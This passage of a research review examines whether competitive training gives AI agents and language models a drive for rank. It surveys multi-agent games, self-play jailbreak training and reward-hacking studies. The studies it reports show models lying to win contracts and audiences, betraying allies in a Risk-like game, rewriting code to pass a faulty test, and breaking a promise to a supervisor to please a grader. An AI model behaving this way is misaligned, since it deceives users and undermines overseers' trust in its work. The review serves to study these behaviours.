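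The payoffs in Gathering usually formed a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. An agent that never fights back spends much of its time out of the game. If both attack, they tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. Yielding is therefore a poor response to aggression in Gathering, although it is the best response in Chicken. Scarcity alone can produce fighting, but a stable dominance relationship also requires a subordinate that loses more by fighting than by yielding.

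In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Raising the reward for a joint capture made the wolves hunt together more. Some learned to meet first and then hunt, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that a larger network helped agents learn the harder behaviour in each game. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. The result fits Zador and LeCun's view that intelligence can serve very different ends.

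More stored experience, however, reduced aggression in Gathering, apparently because agents got better at dodging the beam. It also helped the wolves coordinate.

*Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) used Harvest and Cleanup, two games in which agents share a resource that selfish behaviour can ruin. Some agents had a built-in concern for the other members of their clique. These allies collected less than the agents outside the clique, who took advantage of their restraint. Most of these agents also temporarily fired much more often.

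### Why learners fail to form alliances

Gavrilets and colleagues assumed in their model that individuals become more willing to help past allies. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) asked whether agents could learn to form alliances from their rewards alone.

In one example game, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, each gets a third of a point. If one differs from the other two, it gets nothing and they get half a point each. Against a player that always chooses heads, the other two could both choose tails and take half a point each.

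A learner that tries tails alone gets nothing. If its potential ally also tries tails, the learner gets half a point, but it would have got the same with heads, because the ally would then have been the odd one out. Heads is therefore never worse than tails and often better. Unless the two learners started out as allies, both ended up choosing heads and got a third of a point each.

Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 three-player games at random. In 54% of them, a player with a fixed strategy could put the other two in a dilemma about whether to cooperate.

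They then trained agents on a longer game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each, and on every turn a player must give one of its chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins one point, and players who tie for first share it.

In a three-player game, two players who swap chips can tie and take half a point each, leaving the third with nothing. But whoever gives first helps a rival and may get nothing back. Agents that learned independently soon threw all their chips away, and each got a third of a point.

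Three learning agents did not develop reciprocity by themselves. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one of them with a program that copied another agent's moves, the copied agent learned to ally with the program by giving it chips, and the two shared the win.

Contracts let the agents form alliances. In one version, if two agents proposed the same exchange, the program made both carry it out. Two agents that could sign contracts learned to ally against a third that couldn't. When all three could sign, they competed to be in the winning pair.

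In another version, agents could break their promises but lost a point if they did not deliver within six steps. Agents that act at random early in training break most of their contracts, so they learn never to sign any. To prevent this, Hughes and colleagues made the agents propose randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training. The agents gradually learned to keep their promises and then to seek useful deals.

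DeepMind's overview, *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), describes other agents that could negotiate over who would join a team. They learned to form coalitions and divide the gains roughly according to standard measures of each member's bargaining power.

These results weaken a simple version of the argument from competition. Many-player games can reward alliances, but agents may not discover them unless developers provide contracts, negotiation or partners that reciprocate. Human-written text describes all of these, so language models might discover alliances more easily than agents that start with random behaviour.

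### Agents that anticipate their rivals' learning

Rachum and colleagues suggest that agents might pursue dominance more deliberately if their training took account of how other agents learn. An agent might then act in ways that taught its companions to give it a high rank. Rachum and colleagues did not test this, but other researchers have tried such training methods on pairs of agents.

An ordinary learner adjusts its own settings, a, to raise its payoff V(a, b), and treats its rival's settings, b, as fixed. A method called LOLA, for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", instead tries to raise:

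V(a, b + ηΔb)

Δb is the direction the rival's next update will move its settings, and η is the size of the update the learner expects. Since Δb depends partly on a, the learner can benefit by teaching its rival to yield through its own behavior. Carla the baker benefited from the same kind of effect without calculating it.

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, applied LOLA to Chicken, using agents that could also predict each other's moves. If one player went straight and the other swerved, the first got 40 and the second got 0. If both swerved, each got 30, and if both went straight, each got −30.

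When both agents were ordinary learners, small initial differences decided which one yielded. With LOLA, the outcome depended on η, the size of the update each agent expected the other to make. A learner with η = 3 averaged 33 points against one with η = 1, which averaged 9.8. But a learner with η = 10, which expected even larger updates, got almost nothing against either of them.

With a simplified version of the method and large values of η, both agents could end up going straight, the worst result for both, because each predicted that the other would give way. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar problem in repeated games of Chicken. An agent that modelled its opponent beat an ordinary learner but clashed with one designed to shape its learning.

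In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried a different method with a small language model. Two copies, trained separately, played five consecutive 20-round games of Chicken. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated its weights after every game. The other, the "shaper", updated only after all five, so its reward depended on how its rival played after learning from earlier games.

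When both players were ordinary learners, each run ended with one going straight and the other swerving, and both positions averaged 2 points a round over ten runs. A shaper consistently took the better role, averaging 2.98 points to its opponent's 1.01. Early in training, it sharply reduced how often it swerved, which pushed its opponent into swerving.

The effect seems to have come from training the shaper over a period in which its rival learned. The shaper also saw a summary of earlier rounds, which could have given it an advantage, but when Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a summary of the current game, that was not enough to produce the effect.

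In Chicken Coop, luck determined which agent became dominant, and training gave no agent a reason to influence the outcome. But training rewarded the shaper for winning the dominant role, because that role led to higher payoffs in later games. The shaper is a better example of an agent seeking power as a means to an end, but this doesn't show that it valued dominance for its own sake.

Anticipating a rival's learning can also lead to cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they learned to work it out from the opponent's moves and adapt during the game.

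This made them vulnerable to extortion, in which one player rewards its partner just enough to keep it cooperating while taking more than its share. A new agent that trained against one of these adaptive agents learned to extort it. But when two extorters trained together, each made the other more cooperative. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) had already found this pattern with agents designed to take their partners' learning into account.

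When Weis and colleagues told the agents who their opponents were, cooperation gave way to mutual defection. The agents no longer needed to learn from an opponent's behaviour, and that need had led them to cooperate. In Chicken Coop, by contrast, knowing the opponent's identity made stable ranks possible. Giving agents names and longer games does not by itself push them towards dominance, since the effect also depends on the payoffs and on what the agents must infer.

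Researchers could better judge a shaper's motives by continuing to train it against an opponent that always goes straight and never learns. Refusing to swerve could no longer win the shaper the better role. If it had sought dominance for the points, it should learn to yield, but if it valued dominance for its own sake, it might keep crashing.

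## Language models trained or tested in competition

The agents in Chicken Coop began with random behaviour, so any hierarchy they formed came from training. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing before it competes, and in that writing people boast, bluff, flatter their superiors and gang up on rivals. If the model lies to beat a competitor, it may have learned to lie from the competition or from that writing.

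Only experiments that update a model's weights through competition can show how competitive training changes a model, because testing an already trained model in a contest can show just how it behaves there.

### Winning customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models had three tasks, which were to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to stay truthful.

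The model wrote two versions of each message, which competed for an audience's preference. Another language model played the audience, 20 people with different personalities who commented on both versions and picked one. Training made the model more likely to write messages like the majority's choice. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

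El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the models' messages about 1,024 new products, candidates and news events. In their summary, a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation.

The gains and the harms are on different scales. A gain of 6.3% means that the trained model's pitches won 56.3% of comparisons with the untrained model's pitches. The harms are relative increases, and some start from very low rates. With text feedback, the percentages of messages that GPT-4o flagged were:

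| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

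Llama's 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The 188.6% rise is Qwen's change from about 17 social media posts to about 49, which is much harder to explain by chance.

Two of the three pairs also combine figures from different training runs. Llama's 6.3% gain in sales came from the simpler method, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama, but the 22.3% rise in election disinformation came from Qwen, whose rate rose from 5.70% to 6.97% under the simpler method.

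Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation fell, so a model could win without making more things up. The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age, income and education. The models won at least as often on average, and misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric still rose. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

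The gain in sales carried over to real people, who preferred a trained Llama model's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

### Rivalry or the search for approval

Rivalry may not have caused any of this. The model did not see the competing message when it wrote its own, and the audience's tastes stayed the same. The most appealing pitch for a phone case is therefore the same regardless of the competing pitch, whereas the best move in the hawk–dove game depends on what the opponent does.

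Choosing popular messages is enough to produce changes like most of those in the table. Suppose 2% of pitches contain an invented feature, and these pitches win 60% of their comparisons. Among the winning pitches, the share with an invented feature is then:

2% × 0.6/0.5 = 2.4%

That is a relative increase of 20%. The result would be much the same if the audience scored each pitch separately and training used the higher-scoring half.

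This calculation can't account for the full rise in Qwen's social media disinformation. Even if every post with an invented fact had won, the share of such posts among the winners would only have doubled, to about 3.3%, but the trained model reached 4.79%. Qwen may have learned a broader style, such as giving vivid and exact details, and then made up details when the article didn't supply them. In one of El and Zou's examples, a trained model gave a bombing's death toll as 80, while the article's figure was at least 78.

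El and Zou did not include a condition without a rival. To isolate the effect of rivalry, researchers would need to train one model on comparisons and another on separate ratings from the same audience.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also had models compete to be chosen, but left their weights unchanged. Two models bid for a contract, each with a private profile of its abilities, costs and limits. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who compared their statements with the private profiles. After a session, a bidder reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. The six models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

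When the instructions didn't mention deception, the models' win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48% after the rewrite. The share of turns containing a falsehood rose by 12 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model.

But the models were already lying before they rewrote anything. Between 84% and 94% of their first sessions contained at least one falsehood, compared with between 90% and 98% after the rewrites. The chance to learn from losing made the models lie in more of their turns.

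The models seem to have lied on purpose. When Gemini revised its strategy without guidance, its written reflections showed it choosing to deceive in 80% of turns. This is consistent with lying to win a contract.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. To show that, they would need a population of deceptive bidders that a few honest ones could not displace, but their bidders revised their instructions only once. It is also unclear whether honesty was a losing strategy. When they told the bidders to prioritize honesty in their revisions, Gemini won every contract. Asking for honesty apparently concentrated the false claims in fewer turns. Falsehoods appeared in only about 40% of turns, but the auditor counted more than five false claims per session for Gemini and Kimi, compared with fewer than four after revision without guidance.

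### What ordinary reinforcement learning does in social dilemmas

Neither experiment rewarded a model for doing well against an opponent that was also learning. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models by having them play against themselves, rewarding each side for its own points.

In Trust-and-Split, one of their games, two players divide ten coins over several rounds. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each says how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, they get coins in proportion to what they requested.

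The players earn the most points in total if they reveal their hands honestly and the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins. That player gets 100 points and the other gets nothing, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. But in any single round, a player with the losing hand gains 5 points by asking for all ten coins, while its partner loses 50.

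After ordinary reinforcement learning, every model family tested played greedily in Trust-and-Split, in a similar game without messages and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models at first cooperated more than greedy players would, then gradually defected more. Piche and colleagues labelled the choices "A" and "B" so that the models couldn't just recall advice about a famous game.

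In Trust-and-Split, the models told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. They became selfish without becoming deceptive.

#### Changing the learning rule

Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment, which takes account of how an action affects the other player. An action's advantage is how far its return beats the average from the same situation. Ordinary training uses only the agent's own advantage. Leaving out the discounting of earlier and later rounds, Advantage Alignment uses:

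own advantage now + β × (sum of own past advantages) × (partner's advantage now)

The number β sets the weight of the extra term. Suppose β is 1 and an action takes 1 point from the agent and gives its partner 3. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the total is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, so training encourages the generous action. If they add up to −2, the total is −1 − 2 × 3 = −7, and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to be generous only when the game has gone well for it.

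Piche and colleagues also trained a model on the two players' combined points. In Trust-and-Split, the average scores per round were:

| Training | With a partner trained the same way | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Combined points | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The model trained on combined points was generous to everyone, and greedy agents took advantage of it. The model trained with Advantage Alignment mostly cooperated with models trained the same way and gave greedy agents little. However, it took some advantage of agents that always cooperated, averaging 44.9 points to their 37.1.

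The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs with a Qwen model still ended in greedy play, and all three runs with Olmo 3 broke down.

#### Different opponents, same reward

What a model learned depended on its opponent as well as its reward. Piche and colleagues trained a small model to maximize its own points against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that was set to reason only briefly and could not learn during the experiment. The small model learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins. Another small model, also trained to maximize its own points, learned to cooperate when its opponent was a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, because that agent punished greed.

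Greed worked only against an opponent that didn't retaliate, as in the contests between animals. The first small model learned to deceive an opponent that accepted its claims, but showed no sign of a drive to outrank others.

### A rival that made models safer

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that training language models to attack each other can make them safer. This suggests that rivalry does not in itself corrupt them.

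Liu and colleagues trained five models by having each one play both an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites a request to trick the defender. Half of the original requests are harmful and half are harmless, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything. A separate model judges the result. The defender scores for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, while the attacker scores when the defender fails.

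Liu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version of the game where a refusal always scores zero, no request could draw a harmful answer at a Nash equilibrium. Since the defender can always refuse, it never averages less than zero at equilibrium. If some request could still draw a harmful answer, which scores below zero, the attacker would gain by sending it, so the players would not be at equilibrium. Actual training doesn't reach equilibrium, and some attacks still succeed.

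They included the comparison that *Moloch's Bargain* lacks. They trained one defender on a fixed collection of attacks and another against an attacker that kept learning. For a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the results were:

| | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained against a learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
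| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmful answers, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Answers to harmless requests that look harmful | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

The first four rows show results on test sets of disguised harmful requests. The defender with a live rival did better on three of them and about as well on the fourth, but it refused slightly more harmless requests.

Training against an attacker that was also learning helped because the attacker kept finding new weaknesses. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play.

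The reward seems to affect a model's behavior more than the presence of a rival does. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a false claim brought no penalty if the audience liked it, whereas a harmful answer lost points in the attacker–defender game. Piche and colleagues similarly found that a model playing against itself became greedy when rewarded for its own points and generous when rewarded for the combined points.

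"Safer" here describes the model's behaviour as defender. The same model, with the same weights, learned to write more varied attacks because the attacker earned points for them, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could use those attacks against other models. It learned behaviour that depends on its role, as did the model that learned to play both werewolf and villager.

### Behaviour copied from human writing

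A language model might also treat others as superiors or inferiors without any competitive training, because people do so in the text it learned from. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, Barkett (2026) tested this by adapting a 1972 experiment on people. The experiment neither rewarded the models nor changed their weights.

Two models each rated how positive a film review was, on a scale from 0 to 1. In most conditions, they then learned each other's status, such as "senior expert" or "junior trainee". Each saw the other's rating and could change its own. A model deferred if it moved its rating towards its partner's. Barkett ran about 500 trials in each condition:

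| Pair | Status | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
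| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not mentioned | 75.8% | 75.4% |

Barkett concludes that deference depended more on capability than on assigned rank. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, deferred to GPT-4.1 nano about three-quarters of the time, whether or not it was called the senior expert.

The figures support a more modest conclusion. When the two models had equal status or none, the stronger model deferred about as often as the weaker one, whereas in a hierarchy based on capability the weaker model would defer more. Titles may have little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two copies of one model also probably give the same first rating more often than two different models do. Neither copy can defer when the ratings match, and this alone could explain the lower deference rates among copies.

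The titles clearly affected GPT-4.1 nano. But in a pilot study, describing a partner's doctorate and years of experience made little difference. The large effect appeared only when the prompt specified whose judgement should carry more weight. Barkett interprets this as a model following instructions about whom to believe, which is a role in the sense used here. The models had no chance to seek the senior position or give anything up to keep it.

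As Barkett points out, the models' training data probably also included descriptions of the original experiment and many others like it, so even a close match with human behaviour could be imitation of published findings.

#### Why the developer matters

Models that learned from broadly similar text behave very differently, so human writing can't fully explain their behavior. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 finished models from seven developers on 38 games. The models played against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, and 16 of them, mostly the cheaper ones, also played one another.

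On a measure of competitiveness, all 25 models scored between 0.28 and 0.38. Most also took few risks in a group of games that included two versions of Chicken. But cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

That widest gap isn't a fair comparison, because Opus 4.6 faced only fixed strategies and GPT-5 Nano also faced other models. The differences remain large among models with the same set of opponents. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%. OpenAI's older GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, so cooperation fell in OpenAI's newer small model and rose in Google's.

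Affonso suggests that models learn how to compete from the training text they have in common, while each developer's later training shapes how much they cooperate. The study compared only finished models, so it can't show which part of training caused the differences between them.

The final round of a repeated game also helps show whether a model values cooperation for itself or uses it to earn points, because a good reputation has no further use. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round of ten and never in the tenth, as if cooperation had been a way to earn points. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. It may value cooperation for itself, or it may not have worked out that the last round was different. Researchers could test for a rank drive in a similar way, by checking whether a model still gives something up to stay ahead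 when being ahead can bring it nothing more.

#### Alliances without training

Language models readily form alliances, whereas small reinforcement-learning agents in Gifting did so only when the researchers supplied contracts or a partner that reciprocated. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put already trained models into a four-player game based on the board game Risk. Each player has a secret goal of conquering two regions, and only one player can win. Players can negotiate in private, send troops to help one another and break any promise.

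In one game, the yellow player hid its goal from blue, allied with both blue and green, and then persuaded blue to attack green. After blue betrayed yellow, yellow pretended to forgive blue, renewed their alliance, got more help from blue, and then betrayed blue to win.

These alliances were useful. When O'Neill and colleagues prevented a model from negotiating, its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. But the rules in the models' prompt suggested forming alliances, so they did not come up with the idea on their own.

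The models also negotiated differently from people. Forty human participants played 82 games against them. The humans promised to send troops an average of 0.06 times per deal, compared with 0.38 for a mixed group of models in matching games. The humans also seemed quicker to make a counteroffer. The models were more generous than would be expected if they simply copied human bargaining. Their training as helpful assistants may explain some of the difference.

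The humans won 41.5% of their games, compared with 22.0% for the mixed group, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as the humans. Models deceived their opponents in 21.1% of negotiations without being asked to. A one-sentence instruction encouraging deception raised that rate to 83.0% and the win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%, so a model can appear more ruthless without any change in its weights.

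### Why deception and greed are not a wish for rank

An agent can deceive or play selfishly without wanting rank. A bidder that lies to get a contract may care only about the contract. The greedy player in Trust-and-Split leaves its partner 50 points worse off but gains 5, which is reason enough if it cares only about its own points. It would look more like it wanted rank if it gave up some of its own points to finish further ahead.

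Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, come closest to measuring such a wish. They gave eight finished models choices that set their own points against their lead over another model. One menu was:

| Option | Points for the model | Points for the other model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 |

This menu is a version of the sacrifice test. A model that cares only about its own points should choose A. If it also values each point of lead at w points of its own, option A is worth 5 − 2w and option B is worth 4 + 3w, so B is better when w is above 0.2. Option C becomes the best choice when w is above 2, and D when w is above 3. The more a model values its lead, the further down the menu it should choose.

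Each model chose once, was told whether it was ahead or behind, and could change its choice. It was then shown the other model's supposed choice and could change again. On this menu, Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that left the other model much worse off, even when this made its own result worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 stayed with option B.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues also used a menu where every option left the same gap between the two models, so giving up points could not increase a model's lead. All three models still gave up points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 again chose B, which they justified as fair. So while the earlier choices taken alone suggest that all three models valued being ahead, some may instead reflect a preference for a moderate-looking option, a wish to harm the other model or plain error.

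The prompt also described a 100-point evaluation and told each model whether it was leading or lagging. A model could have taken this as an instruction to win.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires about envy that were written for people. In response to one item, Gemini 2.0 Flash called it "infuriating" that a lesser model had surpassed it. Such answers are weaker evidence than the models' choices, because a model can write an envious character's lines without having any preference about its own rank. When asked directly, the models mostly denied being envious.

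A statistical approach could separate these motives better. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much weight trained models give to their own payoff, their partner's payoff and the gap between the two. In some games, the partners earned a good deal even though the models' choices showed almost no altruism, because choices that raised a model's own payoff also raised its partner's. A partner's earnings are therefore a poor guide to a model's preferences. But the method uses only the size of the gap, so it treats a 10-point lead the same as a 10-point deficit.

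## Whether competitive habits carry over to other settings

Suppose an agent learns to negotiate by playing against rivals, and a hospital then uses it to book scans for patients. The training may have left it with a skill, such as judging well what the other side will accept. It may have left a habit, such as asking for ten slots when it needs six, or a goal, such as coming out ahead of other departments even when a swap would get its own patients seen sooner.

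Only the last of these would support the argument that competitive training creates a drive for rank. Most of the experiments described so far can't test it. The models in *Moloch's Bargain* wrote about new products, but for the same kind of contest, and the small agents that formed hierarchies couldn't attempt a new task.

### Skills learned from games

Skills do carry over. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by self-play on three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation. One network played both sides. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning. For a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, the average scores were:

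| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Imitating a larger model's games, poker only | 37.4% |
| Imitating a larger model's games, all three | 39.7% |
| Self-play, poker only | 43.4% |
| Self-play, all three games | 44.5% |

Learning poker could help with an exam because some questions need the same calculations. In Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip, and one of them may then bet one more. The opponent can put in one chip for a chance to win the three already in the pot, which is worth doing if the chance of winning is above a quarter. A question about lottery tickets needs the same calculation. Liu, Yu and colleagues found examples of such reasoning, and of working through cases one by one, in both the games and the mathematics answers.

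The gain was much smaller, 2 points, for a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions. The gain also depended on the opponent, since training against fixed opponents failed while self-play kept improving the model.

The training method gives a player no credit just for having the better seat in a game, which matters for rank. In noughts and crosses, the player who moves first has an advantage, so the program keeps a running average of the results from each seat and credits a player only with the difference between its result and that average. If the first player averages 0.2 and the second −0.2, a win counts as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 updates.

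Liu, Yu and colleagues tested the models on seven unfamiliar games as well as the benchmarks. None of these tests measured whether a model had become more eager to bluff, threaten or outrank others outside games. Because Kuhn poker rewards bluffing, it would have made sense to check the models' honesty in ordinary conversation.

### Habits, with cheating as the best-studied case

The closest evidence on whether habits carry over concerns a form of cheating called reward hacking, rather than dominance. A model reward hacks when it gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by writing code that recognises a test and prints the expected answer.

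In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study of models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) as evidence that such training makes models misbehave on prompts unlike those they trained on. They attribute this to the models coming to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task.

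Inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training instructions to permit the cheat, partly prevents this spread. The model still learns to cheat, but it no longer learns to do something its developers have forbidden. Højmark and colleagues note that undesirable behaviour can still spread.

If that explanation is right, bad habits should carry over from some contests more than from others. Bluffing is within the rules of poker, so a model that learns to bluff there may not become much more likely to deceive customers. El and Zou's sales models were told to stay truthful, but training sometimes rewarded them for ignoring those instructions, which is closer to forbidden cheating. This comparison is tentative because it extends a finding about coding tests to contests between models.

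Carry-over also differs between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning, and they suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to extend cheating from one problem to the next. When they trained models on examples instead, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models extended cheating much more readily. OpenAI reported in 2026 that models trained to behave well in some areas also behaved better in others, even under adversarial pressure.

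Training can only spread what a model already does at least occasionally. In a small simulation, Soubki and colleagues found that even a trait that went along with reward could not spread if no output showed it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a formula for how much weight a behaviour gains from each batch of training:

gain = k × (share of outputs that show it) × (their average advantage)

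Here k is a constant for the training run. With the same advantage, threats that appear in 2% of a model's messages increase in frequency a tenth as fast as threats that appear in 20%. Competition therefore has more of this behavior to reinforce in a language model, which starts from human writing, than in an agent that starts with random moves.

#### Cheating that agents copy from teammates

A model can also pick up a habit without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. When agents worked alone, 7% did so anyway, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

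Vaid then gave some agents a new problem and an empty record of their teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. In large networks of agents, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

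The models' weights never changed, so the habit lasted about as long as the conversation in which the agent picked it up. The agents were also teammates with no rank to gain, so this was imitation within a group. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't imitate the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### Testing what a model is aiming at

Goals are harder to detect than habits because models with different goals can behave identically in training, as with the robot at the charging dock. A model that does what its developers intend gives the same answers as one that does whatever its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues call the second kind a reward-seeker. To tell the two apart, they changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

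The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing a Python list and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Neither set described how AI models behaved, so the copies couldn't simply imitate other models.

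Both copies then worked on the same coding tasks. The measure, for some feature of the code, is:

gap = (rate when the grader wants it and users don't) − (rate when users want it and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The parties must disagree for this measure to work. In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style and inferred that the leadership must favour it too.

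#### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions generally sided more with the grader. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and European law, the gap changed comparatively little.

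In another task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest, and could finish its work only by breaking the promise. This time the documents disagreed about whether the grader cared more about honesty or about finished work. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
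| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds that the early version would break its promise were about twice as high when it believed the grader wanted the task finished as when it believed the grader valued honesty. For the late version, they were about 68 times as high. Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise nearly as often as it did after reading that the grader wanted the task finished, so most of the difference came from the documents that said the grader valued honesty. Its dishonesty had apparently depended on what it thought would score well.

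The pattern may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the forum user vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one attempt on a different model with a different training run, so it is stronger evidence that the finding has limits than that it is wrong.

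#### From graders to rivals

The o3 experiment shows that reinforcement learning can change what a model's behaviour depends on without anyone intending it. It isn't evidence of a drive for rank, because late in training the model's behaviour depended on the grader's wishes, not on the model's own standing.

Tests for a dominance drive also have to rule out the possibility that an agent is domineering only because it expects this to score well. A negotiating agent might bully other hospital departments for that reason, and it would stop if it came to believe that the grader valued fairness.

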